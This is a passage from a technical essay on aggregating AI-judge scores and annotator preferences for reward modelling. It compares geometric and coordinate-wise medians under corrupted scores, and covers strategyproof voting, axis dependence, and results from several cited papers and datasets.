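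- HelpSteer 2, with 1,000 answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including correctness and verbosity;
- UltraFeedback, with 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes, including honesty;
- HelpSteer 3, where the target is a single number from −4 to 4 for how much better one answer is than another.

They formed four panels of three judges each, with combined sizes of 21, 38, 53 and 89 billion parameters. More judges would have added little, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 on both HelpSteer sets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. In tests on HelpSteer 2, accuracy improved sharply up to three judges and hardly at all with a fourth.

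They then replaced each judge's scores for each answer with corrupt ones at rates from 0% to 50%. They measured the root-mean-square error, a typical distance in points between the panel's scores and the reference scores.

| Corruption | Replacement scores | Geometric median against the mean | Geometric against coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | Within 0.3 points | About equal |
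| Inverted | Correct scores mirrored on the scale | Within 0.3 points | About equal |
| Bimodal-random | 0 or the maximum on each attribute, at random | 1.18 against 1.45 | Geometric median better |
| Cauchy-far | Mostly far off the scale | 9.2 against 4,951 | About equal |

The bimodal-random figures are for the 38-billion-parameter panel on HelpSteer 2 at a rate of 30%, and the Cauchy-far figures are for the largest panel on the same benchmark at a rate of 40%. Acharya and colleagues plot the comparison with the coordinate-wise median as curves and give no numbers for the gap.

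On clean data the geometric median had a slightly larger error than the mean, by 0.9% in the median case and 6.4% at worst. The mean was also slightly ahead when the authors injected correct scores with random noise added, rather than corrupt scores. Theory predicts this because averaging is the best way to cancel unbiased noise. A small loss on clean data seems acceptable if corruption is common.

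How often the output is unreadable depends on the judge. The scoring program records unreadable output as zeros, which made up 0.6% of cases on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, but 33% for the smallest judge on HelpSteer 3. The other three kinds of corruption are artificial. The authors call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step.

The most dramatic result has little bearing on panels of judges. The reference scores on HelpSteer 2 run from 0 to 4, so a guess on that scale is off by at most 4 points per attribute. An error of 9.2 is larger than any such guess could produce. At a rate of 40%, at least two of the three judges are corrupt in 35% of cases, and neither median can then protect the result. Rejecting scores outside the scale would remove most of this corruption before the scores were combined. Annotators' weights have no fixed scale, so the result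 is more relevant to them.

### What the comparison with the coordinate-wise median shows

Acharya and colleagues use an example with two attributes to explain why they measure distance jointly. Three honest judges give scores close to the correct ones, (2.5, 2.5), and a fourth reports (0, 5). Each of the fourth judge's scores is within the permitted range, but the vector as a whole is 3.54 away from the correct scores. They argue that the geometric median gives this judge less weight, whereas the coordinate-wise median does not treat either score as an outlier.

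But the coordinate-wise median gets this example right. If the honest judges agree exactly, the first scores in order are 0, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and the second scores are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 5. The median is 2.5 both times, which shows that a median can resist an outlier without identifying it.

The geometric median's advantage under bimodal-random corruption is real, however. One likely reason is that it can stay closer to the honest judge's scores when two of the three judges are corrupt. At a 30% corruption rate, at least two are corrupt in 22% of cases. Suppose the honest judge reports (2, 2) on a scale from 0 to 4 and the corrupt ones report (0, 4) and (4, 4). The coordinate-wise median is (2, 4), which is off by 2 points, while the geometric median is (2, 2.85), which is off by 0.85. Under zeros or inverted corruption, two corrupt judges report the same vector and both medians return it,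 so the two rules perform equally badly.

This advantage depends on the axes. With the axes rotated by 45°, the coordinate-wise median of the same three vectors is (2, 2), exactly the right answer. Bimodal-random corruption sets each attribute separately to an extreme score, so it lines up with the axes in a way that happens to make the coordinate-wise median less accurate.

Acharya and colleagues list "affine equivariance" among the geometric median's properties but state and prove it only for shifts and orthogonal matrices. Their axes are named attributes, which a developer has good reason to keep, and they did not test rotations of them. Their results are therefore evidence about joint distance, not about whether equivariance under rotations is useful. This evidence comes from only two benchmarks, because on HelpSteer 3 each judge supplies a single number, which makes the geometric and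 coordinate-wise medians the same.

Judges and annotators also differ in whether disagreement suggests error. The experiments compare a panel's scores with a reference that counts as correct, so a judge far from the others is probably wrong. Annotators with different preferences may all be right about what they want. A rule that limits the influence of distant vectors therefore limits a sincere minority as much as a careless or hostile one.

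### Errors with thousands of features

Research in robust statistics on vectors with many entries usually assumes that the honest vectors are normally distributed around a common centre, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) reports that if a share ε of the vectors is corrupt, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times ε. It also reports that the coordinate-wise median's error can be as large as a constant times ε√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) cites a proof that the geometric median's error can also be this large.

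The constants are close too. Suppose 10% of the annotators are corrupt and place their vectors extremely far out in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The overall median in each coordinate is then the 55.6th percentile of the honest entries instead of the 50th, which raises it by 0.14. The total error is 0.14√d, or 8.9 with 4,096 features.

The honest vectors are all about √d from the centre and nearly at right angles to the attack direction. With the geometric median, if the attack moves the consensus by s, each honest vector pulls it back with a force of about s/√(d + s²). This balances the attackers' pull when 0.9·s/√(d + s²) = 0.1, which gives s = 0.112√d, or 7.2 with 4,096 features. That error is only 20% smaller than the coordinate-wise median's. Both errors are small compared with the typical honest vector's distance of 64 from the centre, but both point in the direction the attackers chose.

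One way to reduce the error is to divide the vectors into groups, average each group and take the geometric median of the averages. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) notes that this procedure also doesn't achieve the best possible error bounds. Acharya and colleagues point out that it can't help a panel of three, because each group would contain one judge.

The comparison changes if the corrupt annotators attack a single feature, with vectors that are extremely far out along the first axis and agree with the centre on all the others. The coordinate-wise median then moves by 0.14 in the first coordinate only, so that is its total error. The geometric median is equivariant under rotations, and the honest vectors scatter equally in all directions, so its error is still 7.2, but all of it now falls on the first feature. For two answers that differ by one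 unit of that feature, the predicted difference in reward is off by 7.2 with the geometric median and by 0.14 with the coordinate-wise median.

The coordinate-wise median therefore protects each feature very well, but has a slightly larger error when an attack spreads over all of them. This protection is useful if the axes are features that people care about and might try to manipulate. It is much less useful if the axes are arbitrary outputs of a network, because an attack on a recognisable quality such as length would then usually spread over many coordinates.

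## The case for the coordinate-wise median: honest reporting

Defenders of the coordinate-wise median accept its dependence on the axes because it removes the incentive to exaggerate. An annotator who wants the consensus vector to be as close as possible to their own can do no better than to report honestly. The geometric median does not have this property.

People exaggerate in other settings when they benefit from it. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the clothing company Zara, which used store managers' shipment requests to forecast demand. The managers often inflated their requests when popular items were scarce. The paper also cites a laboratory study in which people misreported more under ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, than under a strategyproof method. Neither example involves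 people who label answers for language models. A contractor who earns a fixed fee per comparison may not care what the model learns, but someone with a political or commercial interest in its answers might.

### One feature

With a single feature, exaggerating has no effect on the median. Suppose an annotator's true weight is 3 and the median is 1. Reporting 300 leaves the median at 1, because the report is still above it. Reporting less than 1 can only lower the median, further from 3. An annotator whose true weight is the median already has the result they want.

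Hervé Moulin published this result in 1980. It holds whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they lie from it on either side. Moulin also described every strategyproof rule of this kind that treats all voters alike. *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) explains that each of these rules takes the median of the voters' reports and some "phantom" votes, which are fixed values that the designer adds. With three annotators and two phantoms at 0, for example, the consensus weight is 0 unless all three annotators agree on its sign.

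Phantoms also solve a problem with even numbers of voters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider two voters with true values 0 and 1. If the rule takes the midpoint, the first voter can report −1 and move the result from 0.5 to 0. Adding one phantom makes the number of votes odd and removes the incentive to misreport.

*Truthful Univariate Estimators* shows that when people's values come from a symmetric distribution, other strategyproof rules estimate the population mean better than the median does.

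### Several features

Applying the median to each coordinate keeps the property because squared distance is a sum over coordinates:

‖z − θ‖² = (z₁ − θ₁)² + … + (z_d − θ_d)².

An annotator's first entry affects only the median of the first coordinate, and a false entry either leaves that median unchanged or moves it further from the annotator's true weight. The same holds for every other coordinate. Misreporting therefore can't reduce any coordinate's contribution to the distance between the annotator's true vector and the vector of medians, so it can't reduce that distance.

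In the three-annotator example, the second annotator's vector is (3, −1), and under the mean they could get that result by lying. They can't gain anything by lying under the coordinate-wise median, because the other two annotators' first entries are both −1, so the median of the first entries is −1 whatever the second annotator reports. The median of the second entries is already −1, the value they want.

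The sum of squares is the same along any perpendicular axes, so the argument also works for rotated axes, provided that the developer fixes them before seeing the reports. It does depend on how annotators measure distance. An annotator might care less about the weights themselves than about the verdicts they produce. The average squared error in the verdicts is

(z − θ)ᵀ Σ (z − θ),

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over feature differences x. If two features tend to rise together, as length and the number of examples might, this expression contains products of errors in different coordinates, and lying can pay.

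Suppose two features, length and examples, each have an average square of 1 and their average product is 0.8. One annotator has the vector (0, 0) and the other two have (−0.8, 1) and (5, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 1), so the first annotator's average squared error is 1. By reporting −0.8 for the weight on length, they move the median to (−0.8, 1) and reduce their error to 0.36, because the negative weight on length partly cancels the unwanted weight on examples.

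*Monotonic Norms and Orthogonal Issues in Multidimensional Voting* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2020) shows which axes give voters no reason to misreport their preferences. If all voters measure distance with the same matrix Σ, the axes must be perpendicular in the geometry Σ defines. If voters weight the features differently, but errors in one feature don't interact with errors in another, only the original axes work. If voters' distances can differ and also include such interactions, no axes work. A developer therefore has to know something about annotators' preferences before choosing axes that keep them honest.

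### When annotators care about the model's answers

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan, Mandal and Kwiatkowska assume that annotators care about what the trained model does. Each of n annotators has a true vector θᵢ and labels m comparisons chosen by the developer. An honest annotator picks answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with θᵢ, while a dishonest one picks them according to some other vector. The developer uses these labels to train a policy, which is the language model's rule for choosing answers. An annotator's utility is the average reward that their true vector gives to the policy's answers, and welfare is the average utility of all annotators.

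A model that maximises the welfare annotators report is easy to manipulate. Suppose two annotators have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model can give an answer with features (0.5, 0.5) or one with features (0.75, 0). The first answer has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator reports (1, −1), the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, so the model gives the second answer and the first annotator's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

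Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single annotator can destroy almost all welfare by misreporting their preference for a feature that nobody cares about. In a simple version, one answer is worth 1 to each of nine annotators and nothing to a tenth. A second answer is worth 0.01 to the tenth annotator and nothing to anyone else, but it also has a large amount of an irrelevant feature. The tenth annotator falsely reports a reward of 10 for that feature, so the developer picks the second answer, and the total true reward falls from 9 to 0.01. This lie would not affect the coordinate-wise median, because the other nine annotators all give the irrelevant feature a weight of 0.

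However, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/n of the best possible welfare. The proof gives every answer its own feature, so that annotators can rank the answers in any order. A strategyproof training method is then a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite.

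Suppose the dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to anybody else, while another answer is worth almost 1 to the dictator and 1 to everyone else. The dictatorship picks the first, for a total of 1, when the second would have given almost n. A rule that only ever chooses between two fixed answers isn't a dictatorship, but it fails when both answers are nearly worthless to everybody.

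Lotteries don't help, because a lottery among dictators never picks the shared choice when every annotator has a different favourite and all have the same second choice. If no reward is negative, a developer can reach the limit of 1/n by drawing one annotator at random and giving that person's favourite answer, which yields at least 1/n of the best welfare on average. With a hundred annotators, a developer who insists on strict honesty in every possible case can therefore guarantee only 1% of the best welfare, and has to restrict the cases to do better.

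### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that is approximately strategyproof under such a restriction. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the vector that makes an annotator's recorded choices most probable. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a vector to each annotator's comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate. It is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the comparisons tested often and wide in the others. Its size is chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region contains the vector behind that annotator's labels.
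3. Take one vector from each region and compute their coordinate-wise median. Do this for every possible combination, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any median in this set gives it.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Step 4 is the pessimistic part. It stops the policy from chasing features whose weights the data leave uncertain.

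The first guarantee limits what annotator i can gain by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is at most

C · κᵢ · √((d + log(n/δ)) / m).

The square root is the usual error in estimating d weights from m comparisons. If annotators could report their vectors directly, the gain from lying would be zero. But the algorithm has to estimate the vectors, and an error can give a median the wrong sign, so an annotator with a small positive weight might do better by reporting a larger one, whose sign is harder to mistake. The factor κᵢ measures how well annotator i's comparisons cover the features that any policy could use, since a liar might steer training towards any policy. It depends on the pairs of answers and not on the labels, so annotators can't change it.

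The constant C grows quickly with the size of the rewards because it includes the reciprocal of the slope of σ at the largest reward, which is about 57 if rewards can reach 4. Even without this factor, the square root is informative only when there are many more comparisons than features. The square root is about 0.1 for ten features and 1,000 comparisons, but about 13 for 4,096 features and the 25 comparisons per person that some personalisation experiments use.

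The second guarantee concerns welfare. If annotators are honest, the policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

C · √(d log(n/δ) / n) + C · n · √((d + log(n/δ)) / m) · κ*.

Here κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy, for the annotator with the worst coverage. The second term is again estimation error, multiplied by the number of annotators, n, because the algorithm takes the median over whole regions. With ten features and 100 annotators, n√(d/m) drops to 1 only when each annotator has labelled 100,000 comparisons. The factor of n remains in the bound even if all annotators have the same preferences.

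The first term stands for the distance between the coordinate-wise median and the mean, since the mean vector maximises average utility. It shrinks as n grows, and the preprint concludes that the policy converges to the best one. But this conclusion relies on a lemma that fails for skewed preferences. Suppose a large population is made up of equal numbers of people like each of the three annotators in the running example. The mean is then about (0.333, 0.333) and the coordinate-wise median is (−1, −1), however many people the developer asks. If each of the policy's average features can be anything between −1 and 1, the best policy goes to (1, 1), with an average utility of 0.67. Using the median leads to (−1, −1), with an average utility of −0.67. Adding annotators makes the median converge to the mean only if the median and mean of each weight are equal in the population, as they are for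 symmetric distributions.

The preprint of *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contains no experiments. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version lists the same results and doesn't mention experiments either. The case for the algorithm is therefore entirely theoretical.

### The box of achievable features

Both guarantees assume that the set of average feature vectors that policies can achieve is a box. In the simplest case, for any list of d numbers between −1 and 1, some policy has those numbers as its average features. The proof also requires the box's sides to be parallel to the axes on which the algorithm takes the median.

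A policy with average features z has average reward μ₁z₁ + … + μ_d z_d under a consensus vector μ. If z can be any point in the box [−1, 1]^d, the best policy sets each zⱼ to +1 when μⱼ is positive and to −1 when it is negative, so only the signs of the consensus weights matter. Under the coordinate-wise median, each sign follows the majority of annotators, so training amounts to d separate votes on whether the model should have more or less of a feature. An annotator with a positive weight on a feature wants +1. Reporting a larger positive weight changes nothing, and reporting a negative one can only move the result toward −1.

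The guarantee fails if the box becomes a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A limit on response length might create this shape, because more of one feature leaves less room for the other. The best policy then puts everything into the feature with the larger consensus weight. Suppose three annotators have the vectors (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (3, 2).

| First annotator's report | Coordinate-wise median | Policy's average features | First annotator's utility |
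|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), honest | (1, 1.5) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| (5, 0.5) | (3, 1.5) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The first annotator doubles their utility by exaggerating. In this case the lie also raises average welfare from 1.33 to 1.5, because the third annotator gains as well, but the second annotator's utility falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

A diamond is a square turned by 45°, so turning the axes by 45° restores the guarantee of honest reporting. The median on one of the turned axes then determines whether the first feature should count for more than the second. Two of the three annotators think it should, so the policy goes to (1, 0) without anyone lying. In this example, the coordinate-wise median keeps annotators honest only if its axes match the shape of the set of feature values the model can achieve.

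Some sets of achievable features don't line up with any choice of axes. If the achievable features fill a disc of radius 1, the best policy's feature vector points in the same direction as the consensus vector. The same lie moves the consensus from (1, 1.5) to (3, 1.5), which is parallel to the first annotator's true vector. This gives them their best possible outcome and raises their utility from 0.97 to 1.12. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because rotating the three annotators' vectors with them produces the same failure. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998) study voting over sets that are not boxes, and find that the strategyproof rules in their setting are medians with phantoms that satisfy an additional condition, which they call the intersection property.

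A real model's achievable features seem unlikely to form a box. A box with ten features has 1,024 corners, and some policy has to reach each one, including the corner where answers are both as short as possible and as thorough as possible. The set also remains a box when the features' units change, but usually not when the features are rotated or sheared, so even if the assumption holds for one description of the features, it will usually fail for another.

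Even a perfect box may not be enough, because developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Suppose there is one feature, and the starting model chooses equally often between two answers, only one of which has it. With a penalty of strength 1, training on a consensus weight μ makes the model give the answer with the feature with probability σ(μ). If three annotators have weights of 0.5, 1 and 3, that probability is 73%. If the annotator with weight 1 reports 5 instead, the median rises to 3 and the probability to 95%. Annotators stop benefiting from exaggeration only if they include the penalty in their own utility, because 73% is then exactly what this annotator wants.

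### Strategyproofness against equivariance under rotations

In the plane, if annotators want the consensus to be close to their own vectors, essentially every strategyproof rule depends on the choice of axes. Kim and Roush proved in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984) that every continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule is a coordinate-wise median with phantoms in some coordinate system. A rule is continuous if small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the result, and anonymous if it doesn't matter who made which report.

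Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, restate the theorem for an odd number n of voters, with n + 1 phantoms, and add that the converse holds. The axes can be any perpendicular pair, as Gershkov and colleagues make explicit, so the developer has to choose which pair to use.

Now suppose that such a rule is also equivariant under shifts and rotations, as the geometric median is. This leads to a contradiction in three steps:

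1. Phantoms stay where they are when all the annotators' vectors shift. A rule that shifts with the vectors therefore can't depend on phantoms at any finite position. Phantoms at plus or minus infinity are still possible, and they make the rule return some other rank instead of the middle one, such as the second-lowest entry.
2. A half turn reverses the order of the entries in each coordinate, so the second-lowest becomes the second-highest. A rule that turns with the vectors has to return the middle entry. It is therefore the ordinary coordinate-wise median in some fixed axes.
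3. In the three-annotator example on those axes, an eighth of a turn should take the median from (−1, −1) to (0, −1.414), but takes it to (0, 1.414) instead.

The same contradiction arises for any larger odd number of annotators, because adding pairs with the vectors (9.24, 3.83) and (−9.24, −3.83) doesn't change the medians. Before and after the turn, each pair contributes one entry above the median and one below it in each coordinate.

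The condition on shifts excludes a trivial exception, the rule that returns (0, 0) whatever the annotators report. That rule is strategyproof, and it is equivariant under rotations because rotating (0, 0) leaves it unchanged.

A related theorem by Peters and colleagues, which Goel and Hann-Caruthers also restate, replaces continuity with Pareto optimality. A consensus vector is Pareto optimal if no other vector is at least as close to every annotator's vector and closer to at least one, which is true exactly when the consensus lies in the convex hull of the annotators' vectors. For an odd number of annotators in the plane, the only anonymous, strategyproof and Pareto optimal rules are coordinate-wise medians without phantoms, so step 3 applies directly.

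This version rules out a compromise in which the developer computes the axes from the annotators' vectors, for example by pointing the first axis in the direction along which the vectors differ most. An annotator can then rotate the axes by misreporting. Rotating all the vectors rotates the result with them, and the result stays in their convex hull, so the method can't be strategyproof.

Kim and Roush found that with three or more features, no continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule is Pareto optimal. The coordinate-wise median can therefore reverse a unanimous preference, and so could any other continuous, anonymous rule that gives annotators no incentive to misreport.

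### How much extra distance honesty costs

One way to measure the cost of the coordinate-wise median is to compare its sum of distances to the annotators with the geometric median's. For an odd number n of annotators in the plane, Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that the ratio of the two sums is never more than

√2 · √(n² + 1) / (n + 1).

This is 1.118 for three annotators, 1.20 for five and 1.40 for 101, and it approaches 1.414 as the number of annotators grows. The vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1) are a worst case for three annotators. Their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with distances that add up to 5, and their geometric median is (0, 1), with distances that add up to 4.47. In the running example the sums are 8 and 7.73, a difference of 3.5%.

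Goel and Hann-Caruthers also prove that no deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule in the plane has a better worst case than the coordinate-wise median. For d features, they cite Reshef Meir's upper bound of √d, which is reassuring for two features but allows a factor of 64 for 4,096.

The choice of axes can reduce the loss from using the coordinate-wise median instead of the mean. Gershkov and colleagues (2019) study votes on two issues by a very large number of people. They measure the loss by the squared distance between the outcome and each voter's preference, for which the mean is best. On any axes, the median's average squared distance is at most twice the mean's. If preferences on the two issues are independent, voting on the original issues is usually not best. Their main example is the US Congress, which in 1974 began to vote on total spending before dividing it among programmes.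 Voting on the sum and then on the difference amounts to turning the axes by 45°. If preferences on the two issues are independent and have the same distribution, from a broad class that includes the normal distribution, this achieves at least 88% of the mean's efficiency.

In the three-annotator example, turning the axes by 45° lowers the coordinate-wise median's average squared distance from 10.67 to 8, compared with 7.11 for the mean. But it raises the sum of unsquared distances from 8 to 8.49. The best axes therefore depend on whether the developer uses squared or unsquared distances, and whoever chooses the axes influences the result, even though no annotator can gain by lying.

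The conflict between honesty and independence from the axes also depends on what people want. In the regression problem that Huang and colleagues study, each person reports one number, the right prediction for their own case, and cares only about the prediction for that case. The method minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors, with more weight on cases whose predictions the model can easily move. An invertible linear change of features leaves these weights the same. Apart from ties, the predictions don't change either, and not even a group can gain by lying. The squared error can be up to d + 1 times the minimum, and no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee a smaller factor. Annotators with opinions on many answers don't fit this model, but the result shows that a rule can give people no reason to lie and still be independent of the axes when they report on single predictions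 instead of whole vectors.

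## The case for voting on attributes or answers people recognise

Both medians combine lists of weights, and a weight on an arbitrary network output means nothing to the annotators. A developer can instead combine opinions about things that people recognise. The axes can be named attributes, such as helpfulness, or annotators can vote on the answers themselves, since the axes don't affect which answer wins. Votes on answers can conflict, however, so that no single weight vector agrees with all the results.

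### Named attributes

The AI judges in RoPoLL score attributes such as correctness and verbosity. If a developer rotated these two axes by 45°, one new axis would measure (correctness + verbosity)/√2 and the other (verbosity − correctness)/√2. No judge scored either quantity, and it is hard to think of a reason to use them. If nobody would want to rotate the axes, the coordinate-wise median's dependence on them does no harm, and the developer can use it to protect individual features.

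A network's feature space can also have named axes. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, as a voter with a fixed direction in that space. They call this a simplification. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that some high-level concepts correspond to directions in a network's features.

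Suppose a developer has d such directions, u₁ to u_d, that are linearly independent, and describes each answer by its d scores uⱼ·φ. If an invertible linear change replaces φ with Aφ, the direction that gives the same scores changes from uⱼ to A⁻ᵀuⱼ. Because the scores stay the same, the annotators' weights on them and the coordinate-wise median of those weights do too. The median therefore no longer depends on how training happened to arrange the network's outputs.

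The developer still has to choose which named attributes to use. "All claims" and "unsourced claims" are both sensible attributes to list next to "sourced claims", but in the earlier example the choice between them changed whether each median rewarded or penalised an extra sourced claim. A short list of attributes also leaves out any preference that nobody thought to name.

### What rotation-invariant learners lose

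*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) suggests that learning algorithms that ignore the choice of axes can need more training data when only a few features matter. An algorithm is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression has this property, with or without an L2 penalty on the sum of squared weights. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, removes this property because it favours weight vectors with many zeros, and a rotation usually turns zeros into other numbers.

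Ng proved that for every rotationally invariant algorithm there is a task in which only one of d features matters, yet the algorithm needs a number of examples at least proportional to d. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of d. In simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant feature among as many as 1,000, the error rate of logistic regression stayed very low with an L1 penalty but approached 50%, the rate expected from guessing, with an L2 penalty.

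*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains lower bounds of this kind by symmetry. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same expected error on every rotated version of a task, so it does no better when the relevant direction is always an axis than when it could point anywhere. An algorithm that uses the axes has far fewer possibilities to consider. In a space with 4,096 axes, twelve yes-or-no answers identify one axis, while an arbitrary direction takes 4,095 numbers to describe.

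*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to random choices that follow a logistic model, such as Bradley-Terry. It assumes normally distributed features and a true vector with only s nonzero weights. With d features and n examples, the expected loss of any rotation-invariant algorithm exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times (d − 1)/n, even if there are more examples than features. Gradient descent with each weight written as a product of two numbers gets within a constant times s·log(d)/n of the minimum. For 10 relevant features out of 4,096, the two numerators are 4,095 and about 83. The disadvantage disappears if the algorithm is trained on the true choice probabilities instead of sampled choices.

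These theorems are about fitting a vector to labelled examples, so they apply most directly to estimating each annotator's weights from a few dozen choices, before a median combines the fitted vectors. If people care about only a few named attributes, an L1 penalty should find their weights from fewer comparisons. With that penalty, the fitted vectors depend on the choice of axes, whichever median combines them.

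The symmetry argument also applies to combining vectors. Suppose every annotator's vector is the same sparse vector plus normal noise of equal size in all directions. A rule that is equivariant under rotations has the same expected error wherever the shared vector points, so it can't benefit from sparsity. The coordinate-wise median depends on the axes, but it can't benefit either. The noise moves every irrelevant weight away from zero, and the median of the noisy weights is almost never exactly zero. In a large sample, the median's squared error is about 1.57 times the mean's in every coordinate, relevant or not. To benefit from sparsity, a rule needs an additional step, such as setting small entries to zero.

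The coordinate-wise median recovers a sparse vector if most annotators give each irrelevant feature a weight of exactly zero, which an L1 penalty makes more likely. For example, suppose there are six features, and each of five annotators has a weight of 1 on the first feature and a weight of 1 on a different one of the other five. The coordinate-wise median is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the geometric median is (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The coordinate-wise median is exactly right if the extra weights are fitting errors. But if they reflect real preferences, all five annotators prefer an answer with one more unit of each of the last five features, and the coordinate-wise median scores that answer no higher. Ng's result therefore favours the coordinate-wise median only if the developer has reason to think isolated weights are mistakes.

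### Votes do not depend on the axes

An annotator's vote on two answers is the sign of the verdict θ·x. An invertible linear change of features leaves this verdict unchanged if the weights θ change to match, so all votes and vote counts stay the same. The verdicts of the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median can change under the same transformation. Annotators who vote on the answers directly don't need a feature map.

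However, people can vote on only a small number of answers, and the model has to respond to prompts that nobody has voted on. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to turn votes into a single weight vector. They start with a fitted vector for each annotator, which predicts that person's vote on any pair of answers. A query is a prompt with two possible answers, and a model with weight vector θ gives the first answer with probability σ(θ·x). The model's impact vector is

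ψ(θ) = E[x(σ(θ·x) − ½)],

where E is the average over the queries that the model will meet in use. The impact vector shows how much more of each feature the model delivers, on average, than a coin flip between the two answers would.

Wojtowicz and colleagues define annotator i's welfare as the average reward they get from the model's choices, minus what they would get if the choices were made by coin flip. This equals θᵢ·ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) is the model's impact vector. Two models with the same impact vector are therefore equally good for every annotator, even if they answer individual queries differently.

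The feasible set contains all the impacts that a model could have. It consists of the averages E[t·x], where t replaces σ(θ·x) − ½ and can be any number between −½ and ½, chosen separately for each query. This set is a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments, one for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every point in its interior is the impact of some weight vector, and of only one if the feature differences span the whole space. A model can approach the boundary only if its weights grow without limit.

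### Voting by issues

In voting by issues, annotators settle each query by a separate vote. Each annotator votes +1 for the first answer or −1 for the second. A function f turns the votes on a query into a number between −1 and 1, and the model gives the first answer with probability (1 + f)/2. The function must respect unanimous votes and must never fall when somebody switches from −1 to +1. Majority rule and the average of the votes both meet these conditions. Using the average is equivalent to following the vote of a randomly chosen annotator on each query, which is called random dictatorship.

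Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such procedure is strategyproof. Annotator i's welfare is

½ E[f·(θᵢ·x)],

and the annotator can affect it only through their own votes. On a query where θᵢ·x is positive they want f to be as high as possible, so they should vote +1. Where it is negative they should vote −1. An honest report casts the best vote on every query at once, and exaggeration is useless because only the sign of each verdict counts.

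The proof doesn't require the set of achievable features to be a box, whereas the coordinate-wise median's guarantee does. The set is a box in the special case where each query changes only one feature. In that case, the coordinate-wise median amounts to voting by issues with majority rule.

The next step is to find a single weight vector with the same impact as the votes, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call compiling the procedure into one parameter. They state the theorem for random dictatorship, but it follows from the one-to-one match between impacts and weight vectors, so it holds for any voting procedure whose impact is in the interior of the feasible set. The compiled model gives every annotator exactly the same welfare as the votes do. Its rewards don't depend on the axes either. If A transforms the features, every impact ψ becomes Aψ, and the weight vector that produces it becomes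 A⁻ᵀθ.

Ordinary training on pooled comparisons already comes close to random dictatorship. If the training queries have the same distribution as the queries in deployment, the pooled model has the same impact as a procedure that answers each query with a randomly chosen annotator's choice. This makes pooled training strategyproof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer. If they choose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, they gain by exaggerating, because an annotator who reports larger weights chooses more consistently and so has more influence. Adding an L2 penalty of strength ρ shifts the impact by −ρ times the fitted vector. The result still doesn't change when the feature axes are rotated, but it now depends on the features' units.

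### Welfare losses in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. The food data come from 19 people involved in the charity 412 Food Rescue, and the trolley problems come from the Moral Machine website. The language-model data, called Community Alignment, cover 2,387 annotators who each made at least 20 comparisons. A frozen network turned each answer into numbers, and the researchers projected the differences between answers onto 15 axes that people can interpret. The other three datasets have named features from the start, such as a patient's years on the waiting list.

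The table compares random dictatorship with the best possible average welfare, which a model achieves by following the sign of the mean vector's score on every query. The majority margin is the share of annotators on the winning side of a query minus the share on the losing side, averaged over queries.

| Dataset | Features | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
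| Kidney allocation | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

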